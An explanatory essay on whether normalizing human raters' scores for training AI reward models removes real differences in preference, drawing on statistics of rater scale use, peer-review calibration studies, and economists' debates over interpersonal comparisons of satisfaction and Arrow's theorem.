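# Whether Normalizing Rater Scales Erases Genuine Differences in Preference

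## What rating scales record and what normalization changes

Rater normalization adjusts the scores that people give to AI answers so that every person has the same average score, the same range of scores, or both. Researchers do this because people use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4. The adjustment helps when two people hold the same opinion but report it differently, but it does harm when one of them really does find the answers worse, because it removes that difference too. The adjusted scores look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which kind of difference was removed.

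Scale use is how a rater (a person who scores AI answers) turns an opinion into a number, whatever the opinion is. A genuine difference in preference is a difference in how good two raters think the same answers are.

### How scores become training data

A rater typically reads a question and an AI system's answer, then picks a point on a scale. For the public dataset in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three raters scored each answer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants rated answers on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The study recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number.

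People can score thousands of answers, but training an AI system takes far more feedback than that. Developers therefore use the scores to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, and then train the AI system on its predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The data are pairs (x, r), where x is a question with its answer and r is the score. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded scores, on average over the dataset. Wang and colleagues measured closeness by squared error, (prediction − r)². Under that measure, the best prediction for an answer with several scores is their mean, so a rater who scores everything low pulls the prediction down.

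Researchers also rank systems by averaging the scores of each system's answers. A harsh rater distorts this ranking mainly when that rater happens to score more answers from one system than from another, which makes the first system look worse than it is.

### Level, spread and the two common adjustments

A rater's level is the average of that rater's scores over the items rated. The spread is how far the scores range around that average, and researchers usually measure it by the standard deviation. For a rater who gave the scores s₁, …, sₙ:

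- level: m = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- spread: d = √( ((s₁ − m)² + … + (sₙ − m)²) / n )
- mean-centring: replace each score sᵢ with sᵢ − m
- z-scoring: replace each score sᵢ with (sᵢ − m) / d

After mean-centring, every rater's average score is 0. After z-scoring, every rater's scores also have a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the number of standard deviations an answer lies above or below that rater's average. Neither adjustment changes a rater's ranking of the answers.

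Raters differ a great deal on both numbers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports aesthetic ratings in which raters' levels ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) compared raters who had all scored the same translations from 0 to 100. One rater never scored below 52, while most of the others gave some scores under 25.

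There are clear reasons to adjust ratings. *ELQA* (2022), which compares answers to questions about English, uses z-scores because some raters could be more generous than others even if they agree on which systems are better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) argues that researchers who trust all raters equally would not want the harsh ones to dominate a ranking. *QoNext* (2025) applies z-scoring to 15,768 ratings from more than 70 people to "eliminate individual scaling bias". That phrase attributes the whole gap between raters to scale use and none of it to genuine differences in preference.

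Agreement between raters can rise after normalization whether or not the differences it removes were bias. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 people rate translations on a 5-point scale, z-scored the ratings by rater, averaged them and trained a reward model on the result. Agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They suggest that raters have individual biases toward certain regions of the scale and that normalization corrects them, which is plausible for translation quality. But alpha penalizes differences in level between raters, so it would tend to rise once normalization removed those differences, whatever their cause.

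Some researchers use stronger adjustments than z-scores. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a paper on evaluating image edits, rejects z-scores because 1-to-5 ratings are discrete and do not follow a bell curve. It replaces each score with its percentile among the same rater's scores before training a reward model. This keeps the order of each rater's scores but discards their level, their spread and most of the shape of their distribution.

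### Raters A and B

Suppose that A and B score the same two answers out of 100, and that both prefer the first.

| Rater | First answer | Second answer | Level | Spread | Mean-centred | z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 70 | 72.5 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 | +1, −1 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | +7.5, −7.5 | +1, −1 |

The example adapts one by Kirk and colleagues, who print B's scores as 5 and 20. That order contradicts the preference they assume for B, so the table lists them as 20 and 5.

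Mean-centring removes the 60-point gap in level but leaves B's preference for the first answer three times as large as A's. Z-scoring also removes this difference in preference, making A and B indistinguishable, because with only two answers, any two unequal scores become +1 and −1. Over a longer list, as Knowles and Lo point out, z-scores preserve the shape of a rater's distribution, so a rater who scores mostly at the extremes still looks different from one who scores mostly in the middle.

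B's scores of 20 and 5 could be explained in two ways. B may think about as well of the answers as A does but mark more harshly. In that case B's 20 corresponds to A's 75, and normalization corrects a fault in the measurement. Alternatively, both answers may serve B badly. Kirk and colleagues imagine that A and B come from communities with divergent preferences, and that all the available models perform poorly on B's questions. B's 20 then means roughly what a 20 from A would have meant, and normalizing B's scores would, in their words, "flatten this signal". They add that their data cannot separate the two explanations. No table of scores can do so without a further assumption.

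Spread is ambiguous in the same way. B's gap is 15 points and A's is 5. B may use more of the scale to express a preference of the same strength, or B may care more about the difference between the answers. Z-scoring treats the larger gap as a difference in how the raters use the scale.

Asking for comparisons instead of scores does not avoid these problems. Many developers show raters two answers and ask only which is better. An advantage, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that people need not give consistent absolute ratings, because the reward model then depends only on differences between rewards. But A and B would both pick the first answer, so their records would be identical even before any normalization. Kreutzer and colleagues ran into the same limit with ties, because their comparison format did not let raters indicate whether both translations were good or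 both were bad.

### Other reasons for a low average

Harshness and bad service are not the only possible explanations of a low level, and three others are common enough to confuse the picture.

B may have seen worse answers. The example rules this out because both raters score the same two, but in many datasets each rater scores a different batch. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) warns that raters with unusual averages may have judged their own batches correctly. Subtracting such a rater's level would then make poor answers look better than they are. Knowles and Lo recommend giving all raters a shared set of items and computing each rater's average and standard deviation only from that set. This rules out batch differences as an explanation, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. In *Two Emojis of Difference*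 (2026), for instance, three raters scored the same outputs from eight AI systems and still had levels of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31.

B may have answered carelessly. Pan and colleagues list fatigue and inattention among the sources of faulty scores, and Knowles and Lo add haste and misreading. Normalization does little to fix such scores and can make them worse. Knowles and Lo describe one rater who gave all 100 scores between 83 and 87, more than half of them exactly 85. From the counts they report, that rater's standard deviation is about 0.8 points. Z-scoring therefore turns a one-point difference on the slider, which may be as little as six pixels on the screen, into about 1.3 standard deviations. The rater may have had real but faint preferences, or may have barely moved the mouse.

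Carelessness can also raise scores, in which case the harsher rater is more accurate. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* considers experts who grade translations by marking errors, with the hypothesis that the errors they mark are mostly real but some experts overlook many more than others. A low score would then be a sign of thoroughness. One of the paper's adjustments therefore puts all raters on the same average, then gives back some weight to those who found more errors.

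Or B may have understood the criterion differently, scoring "helpfulness" by whether the answer was complete while A scored it by whether the answer was correct. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) treat disagreement as noise when it comes from unclear guidelines, inattention or error, and as signal when it comes from personal beliefs and experience. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a rater who seems to have misread the instructions, and so to need better ones, may instead have a different idea of what help consists of, which is a preference. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with judgments of toxic language, acknowledges that differences of opinion are often hard to separate from other kinds of disagreement.

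Wang and colleagues' project shows how these causes get mixed together. After they clarified their guidelines on edge cases, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Some of the original disagreement was therefore probably misunderstanding. But over the same period they removed raters who consistently disagreed with others and kept only the three scores for each answer that agreed most closely. Those steps would have raised agreement even if every dissenter had understood the task. The researchers later dropped about 10% of samples for excessive disagreement, while acknowledging that such differences can come from individual preferences.

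### Which differences disappear, and when that matters

Mean-centring removes every difference in level between raters, whatever the cause, and z-scoring also removes every difference in spread. Differences in how raters order the answers remain, and these can be large. The three raters in *Two Emojis of Difference* had pairwise correlations of only 0.17 to 0.18, and correlation ignores level and spread. This narrows the question to how much of the gap in level and spread reflects genuine differences in preference, and for which uses of the scores keeping those differences would have changed the result.

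Mean-centring is harmless when every rater scores every answer and the aim is to pick the best one, because it shifts every answer's average by the same amount. Raw scores from raters A and B average 47.5 for the first answer and 37.5 for the second. After mean-centring, the averages are +5 and −5, so the first answer still leads by 10 points.

Z-scoring is riskier, even in this example. If B instead prefers the second answer and scores the two 5 and 20, the raw averages are 40 and 45, and the second answer wins because B's scores are further apart than A's. After z-scoring, the two answers tie. The tie is fair if B merely uses more of the scale, but it erases a real difference if B had more at stake.

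Normalization can erase more when raters score answers to different questions, as in PRISM, where participants wrote their own. Suppose B asks about subjects the models handle badly. B's raw scores are then far below A's. After mean-centring, both sets average 0, and the adjusted scores give a reward model trained on them no evidence that answers to questions like B's are worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied a related adjustment to the outputs of reward models. Adding a constant to all the scores for one question never changes which answer to that question ranks first, but it can change which answers are kept when a developer selects the best 30% from a large pool. Subtracting a separate average for each question lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected answers for all six main reward models tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. This adjustment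 was by question, not by rater, so the result applies to rater normalization only to the extent that raters differ in which questions they score.

A rater's average rating matters most when the purpose is to find out which people a system serves badly. Mean-centred scores cannot show this, because centring sets every rater's average to 0.

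## What a table of ratings can and cannot reveal

Raw scores preserve each rater's overall level, but more ratings on the same scale cannot show whether a low level comes from harsh marking or low satisfaction.

### A model of one score

Suppose that rater j scores answer i. The score depends on how good the rater finds the answer and on how the rater turns that opinion into a number:

score = aⱼ + bⱼ × uᵢⱼ + noise

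Here uᵢⱼ is how good rater j finds answer i. aⱼ shifts all of that rater's scores up or down, so a harsh rater has a low aⱼ. bⱼ, which is always positive, is how many points the rater's score rises when uᵢⱼ rises by one unit. Together, aⱼ and bⱼ make up the rater's scale use. Noise covers slips, moods and anything else that would change if the rater scored the same answer again.

The opinion itself has three parts:

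uᵢⱼ = qᵢ + dⱼ + tᵢⱼ

- qᵢ is the quality of answer i that all raters recognize.
- dⱼ is rater j's general satisfaction, meaning how much better or worse this rater finds answers overall than other raters do. (It is not the spread, which d stood for earlier.)
- tᵢⱼ is the rater's particular taste for answer i, which averages zero over the answers.

Two raters may differ in how harshly they mark (aⱼ) or in how satisfied they are (dⱼ), but researchers see only their scores.

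### Why level and spread stay ambiguous

Take any number c. Lower the rater's satisfaction by c, so that dⱼ becomes dⱼ − c, and raise aⱼ by bⱼ × c to compensate. The score is now:

(aⱼ + bⱼc) + bⱼ(qᵢ + dⱼ − c + tᵢⱼ) + noise
= aⱼ + bⱼc − bⱼc + bⱼ(qᵢ + dⱼ + tᵢⱼ) + noise
= aⱼ + bⱼ(qᵢ + dⱼ + tᵢⱼ) + noise

If a rater is less satisfied with every answer by some amount c but marks more generously by the same amount, the c cancels and the rater's row of scores stays the same.

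Spread has the same problem. Multiplying bⱼ by a positive number k and dividing every uᵢⱼ by k leaves the product bⱼ × uᵢⱼ unchanged. The shared quality qᵢ has to stay fixed, because other raters' scores also depend on it, but dⱼ and tᵢⱼ can absorb the change. So we can't tell from the ratings whether a rater has mild opinions and stretches them across the scale or has strong opinions and compresses them.

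Rater B from the earlier example, who scored two answers 20 and 5, shows both problems. Suppose that rater A, who gave 75 and 70, reports opinions exactly as they are (a = 0, b = 1). At least three accounts of B fit perfectly:

| Account of B | a | b | B's opinion of the first answer | B's opinion of the second | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes both answers | 0 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 20, 5 |
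| Likes both, marks harshly | −60 | 1 | 80 | 65 | 20, 5 |
| Agrees with A exactly | −205 | 3 | 75 | 70 | 20, 5 |

(The −205 looks extreme only because it is the score that the formula would give to an answer B found worthless.)

More ratings do not help. If B scores a thousand more answers, each new score will still fit all three accounts, though B's opinion of the answer will differ between them. Having B score the same answers again averages out the noise, but this only makes the estimate of the sum aⱼ + bⱼdⱼ more precise, not the estimates of its parts. Each additional rater adds a new aⱼ and a new dⱼ. Statisticians call such quantities "not identified". Separating them takes either information from outside the table, such as replies to calibration questions, or an assumption. Many-facet Rasch models, for example, assume that a rater's leftover tendency to score low is severity.

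Psychologists face the same problem when they compare groups on a questionnaire. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) explains that the standard model cannot estimate each group's mean and standard deviation while also estimating how every question works in every group. The usual remedy is to assume measurement invariance, meaning that the same underlying opinion produces the same answer in every group, and to fix one group's mean at 0 and its variance at 1. Any gap between groups then counts as a genuine difference in opinion. Rater normalization resolves the same ambiguity by assuming the opposite, that the gap comes entirely from how raters use the scale.

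When raters only pick the better of two answers, aⱼ and dⱼ cancel out, but a similar problem remains. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models raters who also favour some attribute of an answer, such as length. Each answer has a quality that all raters share, plus a bonus for the attribute that varies by rater. The paper proves that if raters' comparisons overlap enough, the votes determine how the raters' bonuses differ from one another, but not the average bonus. Adding a constant to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from every rater's length bonus changes no vote, so the votes cannot show whether long answers are better or all the raters are biased towards length. Someone has to choose between these explanations, which the paper calls "a normative decision".

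Whether to count a bonus shared by raters as bias or quality can matter a great deal. In a test with simulated raters, standard training raised the probability that a model used a favoured kind of signature from 0.5 to 0.96. The proposed method, which by default counts the shared bonus as bias, removed 81% to 95% of that shift. Even differences between raters count as bias only because the method's model of the ratings defines quality as whatever raters share. A rater who votes for long answers more often than other raters do may prefer them.

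### Better predictions do not settle the question

Predicting new ratings well does not prove that a model of scale use is right. *Preference-based Graphic Models for Collaborative Filtering* (Jin and Si, 2012) models film ratings with one variable for a user's preferences and another for their ratings, since some users rate everything higher than others do. Its model predicted ratings better than all five existing methods in the comparison.

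*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) did something similar with AI answers, using scores from 1,394 participants in PRISM. It fitted a slope and an offset for each participant, relating their scores to the predictions of a single reward model, and pulled the estimates towards the average for participants who had given few ratings. On ratings held back from the fitting, the typical error fell from 25.5 points out of 100 with one line for everybody to 23.3 with a separate line for each participant. Most of the gain came from the offsets.

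Raj describes the slopes and offsets as calibration, but in the terms used here, each offset mixes aⱼ with bⱼdⱼ, and each slope mixes bⱼ with how much the rater cares about what the reward model measures. The predictions would be exactly as good if the offsets reflected satisfaction and the slopes reflected values. Raj partly accepts this, attributing most of the variation in slopes to "between-rater value differences" because the slopes vary far more than rating noise can explain. That shows that the raters really differ, but not whether they differ in values or in how they use the scale.

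### What the scores do reveal

A rater's scores show how that rater ranks the answers, apart from noise, whatever the values of aⱼ and bⱼ. This is because bⱼ is positive, so an answer the rater finds better gets a higher score.

The relative size of a rater's own gaps also survives. The gap between two scores is bⱼ times the gap between the two opinions, so dividing one gap by another cancels bⱼ. Suppose that three more raters, C, D and E, score the same three answers:

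| Rater | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80 | 60 | 50 | +1.34, −0.27, −1.07 |
| D | 30 | 25 | 15 | +1.07, +0.27, −1.34 |
| E | 35 | 15 | 25 | +1.22, −1.22, 0.00 |

C and D rank the answers the same way, but C's first gap is twice the second (20 points, then 10), while D's first gap is half the second (5 points, then 10). No values of aⱼ and bⱼ can make their opinions identical, so they differ in taste.

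C and E rank the second and third answers in opposite order. C scores the second answer 10 points above the third, while E scores it 10 points below. Harshness alone would lower both of E's scores without changing their order. The reversal is a genuine difference, and z-scoring preserves it. C still prefers the second answer by 0.80 standard deviations, and E still prefers the third by 1.22. Noise can also produce a reversal, so a reversal is stronger evidence of differing preferences if the raters repeat it when they score the answers again.

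However, a crossing doesn't reveal a rater's level. E may be the most satisfied of the three raters or the least. Raters can also differ greatly in level but have few crossings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raters' average scores varied widely, but the order implied by each rater's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.87 with the group's consensus.

Comparing C with D, unlike comparing C with E, also requires assuming that raters use the scale linearly. If D treats the step from 15 to 25 as smaller than the step from 25 to 30, D's opinions may match C's. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested linearity directly for a life-satisfaction question with 11 possible replies. They asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to space the replies along a line to show how far apart they had taken neighbouring numbers to be. On an index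 where 0 means equal spacing and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale, the average was 0.174. About 36% of people said they had wanted perfectly equal spacing, and very few scored above 0.5.

That is close to linear, but not close enough to treat the gaps between ratings as equal. With equal spacing, each of the ten steps would cover 10% of the scale. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, an index of 0.174 means the steps have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so one step can easily be twice as large as another. When they re-analysed published research on wellbeing, plausible amounts of non-linearity rarely reversed the direction of a statistically significant result but could substantially change the relative size of two effects. Their study concerns life satisfaction, and people may space a scale for AI answers differently. Linearity also doesn't make raters comparable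 with each other, since two raters can both use the scale perfectly evenly and still have different values of aⱼ and bⱼ.

### What z-scoring assumes

The model also shows exactly what z-scoring takes for granted. Write ūⱼ for rater j's average opinion of the answers that rater saw. Leaving noise aside, the rater's level is aⱼ + bⱼūⱼ, and the spread is bⱼ times the standard deviation of the rater's opinions. A z-score is therefore:

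(aⱼ + bⱼuᵢⱼ − aⱼ − bⱼūⱼ) / (bⱼ × standard deviation of opinions)
= (uᵢⱼ − ūⱼ) / standard deviation of opinions

Z-scoring removes both aⱼ and bⱼ, along with the rater's average satisfaction and any difference in how strongly raters feel. Treating equal z-scores from two raters as equal opinions assumes that **every rater has the same average and variance of satisfaction over the answers that rater saw**. For rater B, this assumption is true if B agrees with A exactly and false if B dislikes both answers, but B's scores are the same in either case.

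Noise also increases the spread of a rater's scores, so dividing by that spread shrinks an erratic rater's real preferences more than a steady rater's.

The assumption becomes stronger when raters see different answers. A rater's average satisfaction is then the average shared quality of their batch plus dⱼ, and this total has to be the same for every rater. If researchers randomly assign many answers to each rater, the batches will be about equally good, so only differences in dⱼ remain a concern. If each rater gets only a few answers, a rater can easily get a bad batch by chance.

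PRISM participants shaped their own batches. They wrote the questions, and after the first round of each conversation, every answer came from the model they had just scored highest. Kirk and colleagues point out that the answers a participant sees could all be poor, all be good or differ widely. Assuming that all batches have equal averages and variances rules out these differences.

Simulations can make z-scoring look safer than it is. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulated a conference where each reviewer scored three papers and each paper had three reviewers. Every paper had one true quality, which each reviewer distorted with a personal slope and offset. Ranking the papers after z-scoring each reviewer's three scores produced significantly fewer errors than ranking them by average raw score. But the simulation left out dⱼ, so no reviewer was genuinely less satisfied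 than another. The result shows that z-scoring can help, even with very small batches, when reviewers' levels differ only because they use the scale differently.

John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, cite this as an example of what can happen when each reviewer scores too few papers for a reliable correction.

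### Ranking items when scale use can take any form

Wang and Shah asked how useful scores are if researchers assume almost nothing about how reviewers use the scale. In their setting, each item i has one true value xᵢ, and reviewer j reports fⱼ(xᵢ), where fⱼ can be any function, linear or not, that gives better items higher scores. Wang and Shah call such distortions miscalibration. The aim is to put the items in the right order, and an adversary may choose the functions to make this as hard as possible.

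Wang and Shah used a very small case to show that scores can be useful under these conditions beyond the rankings they give, contrary to what many researchers believed. In their case, two reviewers each score a different item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared the two items, so a method based on rankings can only guess which is better and is right half the time.

Choosing the item with the higher score is no better than guessing in the worst case. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, the first reviewer reports them exactly, and the second adds 1. The second reviewer's item then always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of reviewers.

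A rule that uses chance does. If the scores are y₁ and y₂, choose the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = |y₁ − y₂| / (1 + |y₁ − y₂|)

and otherwise choose the other item. The rule always leans towards the higher score, and it leans further when the gap is larger. (Other increasing functions with values from 0 up to 1 would also work for w.)

To see why this works, give the two items true values of 0.8 and 0.3, and keep the same two reviewers:

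1. If the exact reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The worse item scores higher, by 0.5. Then w is 1/3, and the rule picks the better item with probability 1/3.
2. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The better item scores higher, by 1.5. Then w is 0.6, and the rule picks the better item with probability 0.8.

Each case is equally likely, so the rule is right about 57% of the time. The gap is larger in the second case because the effects of quality and generosity add together, while in the first they offset each other.

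This holds for any two reviewers. Suppose item 1 is better, and define its lead as its score minus item 2's score. This lead is f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) under one assignment and f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂) under the other. The two leads add up to [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)], which is positive because both reviewers score better items higher. So if item 1 trails under one assignment, it leads by a larger margin under the other, and the rule gives the correct ranking with more confidence than it gives the wrong one.

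Wang and Shah also showed that the rule still beats guessing when scores contain random noise. When reviewers each score one of two items, comparing the items' mean or median scores can be no better than guessing, however many reviewers there are. But pairing the reviewers, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always beats guessing. For longer lists of items, they built a method that recovers the correct ranking more often than any method based only on rankings, provided that all true orders are equally likely beforehand.

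This protection makes the rule less accurate when reviewers report their true values. In a simulation of the two-item case where both reviewers did so, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while always choosing the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added 1, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and always choosing the higher score would have been no better than guessing.

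### Does an item have one true value?

Wang and Shah assume that xᵢ is the same for every reviewer. In the model used here, this removes dⱼ and tᵢⱼ, so any disagreement in level is miscalibration by definition. They list subjectivity among the problems still to be addressed together with miscalibration.

The assumption is less of a problem for level than it might seem. Suppose that reviewer j really is less satisfied, so that the reported score is fⱼ(xᵢ + dⱼ). This is still an increasing function of xᵢ, so the theorem already allows for it. The method finds the better item whether a low scorer is harsh or dissatisfied, but it cannot be used to determine which.

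Differences in taste are a more serious problem. If one reviewer prefers the first item and another prefers the second, and noise is not the cause, then no single pair of true values fits both reviewers, so the method has no correct order to find.

Peer review offers some evidence on how common this is. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-analysed scores from the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They split each score into the paper's shared quality, an offset for the reviewer and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. These had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Without the offsets, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share. This may overstate differences in taste, because the remainder also includes careless or inconsistent scoring, which can't be separated out when each reviewer scores a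 paper only once.

The conference also had two committees review the same 166 papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, which is lower than Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts. The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers, and the same variances imply about 0.75 between averages of three reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 with the figure for individual reviewers and regard it as consistent with their model.

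Cortes and Lawrence treat the offset as a difference in how reviewers interpret the scale, so they remove it and keep the reviewer's opinion of each paper. But the scores are also compatible with the offset being partly a real difference in opinion. If reviewers' opinions of individual papers differ as much as the model suggests, those differences need not average out to zero for every reviewer. Some reviewers may care more about novelty, for example, and so find most papers disappointing. At this conference the offsets made up only about 9% of the total variance, so misreading them would have changed relatively little.

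Rater offsets can be much larger. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applied the same model to people who scored the quality of reviews. The variance of the offsets, relative to the variance in shared quality, was 0.78 for authors and about 0.45 for other evaluators, compared with 0.19 for the 2014 paper scores. The study suggests that authors may be more likely to be miscalibrated. But authors have more at stake in reviews, so some may have been genuinely more pleased or disappointed with the ones they read.

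## Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

Economists and philosophers argued over the same ambiguity long before anyone scored AI answers. They debated whether one person's satisfaction, or gain in satisfaction, can be compared with another's, a question known as interpersonal comparability. Anyone who averages ratings assumes it can, because an average counts ten points from one rater the same as ten points from any other.

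### Whether satisfaction is comparable at all

In the early twentieth century, many English economists defended redistribution with the law of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that the more of something a person has, the less that person values another unit of it. They argued that a pound therefore matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production does not fall.

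The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) accepted the law for a single person but rejected using it to compare two people. He argued that if two observers disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another, they can ask that person or watch what the person chooses. But if they disagree about whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than another gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because each person may claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and neither person can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people."

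Robbins granted that people make such comparisons every day, but he thought they did so by convention. When setting taxes, Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. A visitor from a caste society might insist that his own caste gets ten times as much, and Robbins held that no observation could prove the visitor wrong. He thought people could defend the assumption of equality as convenient or as morally required, but he objected to economists presenting it as science.

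People use a rating slider to report how satisfied they are, so the argument applies to it directly. If Robbins is right, z-scoring is a convention much like the tax one, since it treats all raters as equally satisfied on average and as having opinions of equal strength. Leaving the scores alone is also a convention, one that treats equal numbers as equal satisfaction.

John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defended comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. He starts with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy the concert most. Nobody finds it meaningless to wonder which friend that is. In Harsanyi's account, the owner is estimating each friend's satisfaction, V(A, R), where A is the friend's situation and R is the friend's psychological characteristics, which come from genes, education and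 experience. V stands for psychological laws that are the same for everyone, so people differ in taste because they differ in R.

Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and will often be wrong, especially about people whose cultural and social backgrounds differ greatly from ours. But a judgment can be meaningful even if it may be mistaken. He is troubled by the case of people who claim to greatly enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that doesn't move the observer. There may be no way to tell whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. Such cases may be more common among ratings of AI answers, where a rater can give low scores to answers on a subject that the other raters know nothing about.

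Robbins could reply that a V shared by everyone is just another convention, and Harsanyi describes no observation that would establish it. But if satisfaction depends on A and R, as Harsanyi holds, then facts about the raters and what they needed from the answers are evidence for how to read a low score. The score alone is not enough to interpret it, which is consistent with the algebra in the previous section.

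### Arrow's theorem

If nobody can compare satisfaction between people, a group has to decide using only how each person ranks the options. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any method of doing so is satisfactory. He began with a familiar problem for majority voting. Three voters choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
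|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
| 2 | Cold war | Hot war | Disarmament |
| 3 | Hot war | Disarmament | Cold war |

Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. The majority's preferences therefore go in a circle, and there is no best option.

Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states the theorem in a form that keeps its assumptions apart. There are at least two people and three options, and each person has a utility (a number for how good the option is) for every option. A rule has to turn any such set of numbers into a consistent group ranking, and it should meet four conditions:

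- If everyone finds X better than Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on people's utilities for X and Y. This is "independence of irrelevant alternatives".
- Replacing one person's utilities with other numbers in the same order changes nothing. This condition rules out comparisons between people.
- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

No rule meets all four.

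Ratings record how far apart a person finds two options as well as which one they prefer, but this extra information does not by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the theorem still holds when the gaps between one person's own utilities are meaningful, as long as each person's numbers have their own unknown offset and multiplier. A table of ratings with unknown aⱼ and bⱼ meets this condition.

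Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show why. Independence lets the rule look at only two numbers per person, and a suitable multiplier and offset can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. Divide rater B's 20 and 5 by 3, add 68⅓, and they become rater A's 75 and 70. The size of the gap therefore carries no information, and the rule is back to knowing only which option each person prefers. "Cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", Sen wrote, in a line that Baccelli quotes. (Cardinal utilities are those whose gaps mean something.)

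A group can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by allowing comparisons between people, or by giving up independence and letting other options affect how X and Y rank. Normalization does the second, since a rater's z-score for X depends on every answer that rater scored. Baccelli argues persuasively that rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up still compares people, although many social choice theorists regard such methods as proof that groups can do without comparisons. The method compares how far up each person's own range an option falls. Normalization therefore builds in one particular comparison between raters, which may or may not be the right one.

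### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Sen also classified rules for group decisions by the comparisons between people they need. He did this by asking which changes to people's utilities don't affect a rule's decision. For example, if adding 30 to all of one person's utilities never changes the decision, the rule doesn't use how that person's level of utility compares with anyone else's.

Utilitarianism picks the option with the highest total utility. As Harsanyi explains, this requires people's gains to be comparable, because the rule weighs what some people gain against what others lose. Their utilities don't have to start from the same zero. For example, a concert ticket should go to the friend whose evening it would improve most, regardless of how happy each friend already is. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) state the condition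 formally, allowing a different constant to be added to each person's utilities but requiring any multiplier to be the same for everyone.

Helping the worst-off requires comparing people's levels of utility rather than the sizes of their gains. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by the position of its worst-off members. Maximin, the version of this rule that uses utilities, picks the option whose lowest utility is highest, so applying it requires knowing who is worst off. Transforming the utilities doesn't affect the choice, as long as the transformation preserves their order and is the same for everyone.

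| Rule applied to ratings | What raters' scores must have in common | Changes that cannot alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | The value of a point | A separate constant for each rater, one positive multiplier for all |
| Highest score from the least satisfied rater | The meaning of each level | Any order-preserving change, the same for all raters |
| Fewest dissatisfied raters | The line between satisfied and dissatisfied | Any order-preserving change that moves no score across that line |
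| Majority vote between pairs | Nothing | Any order-preserving change, different for each rater |

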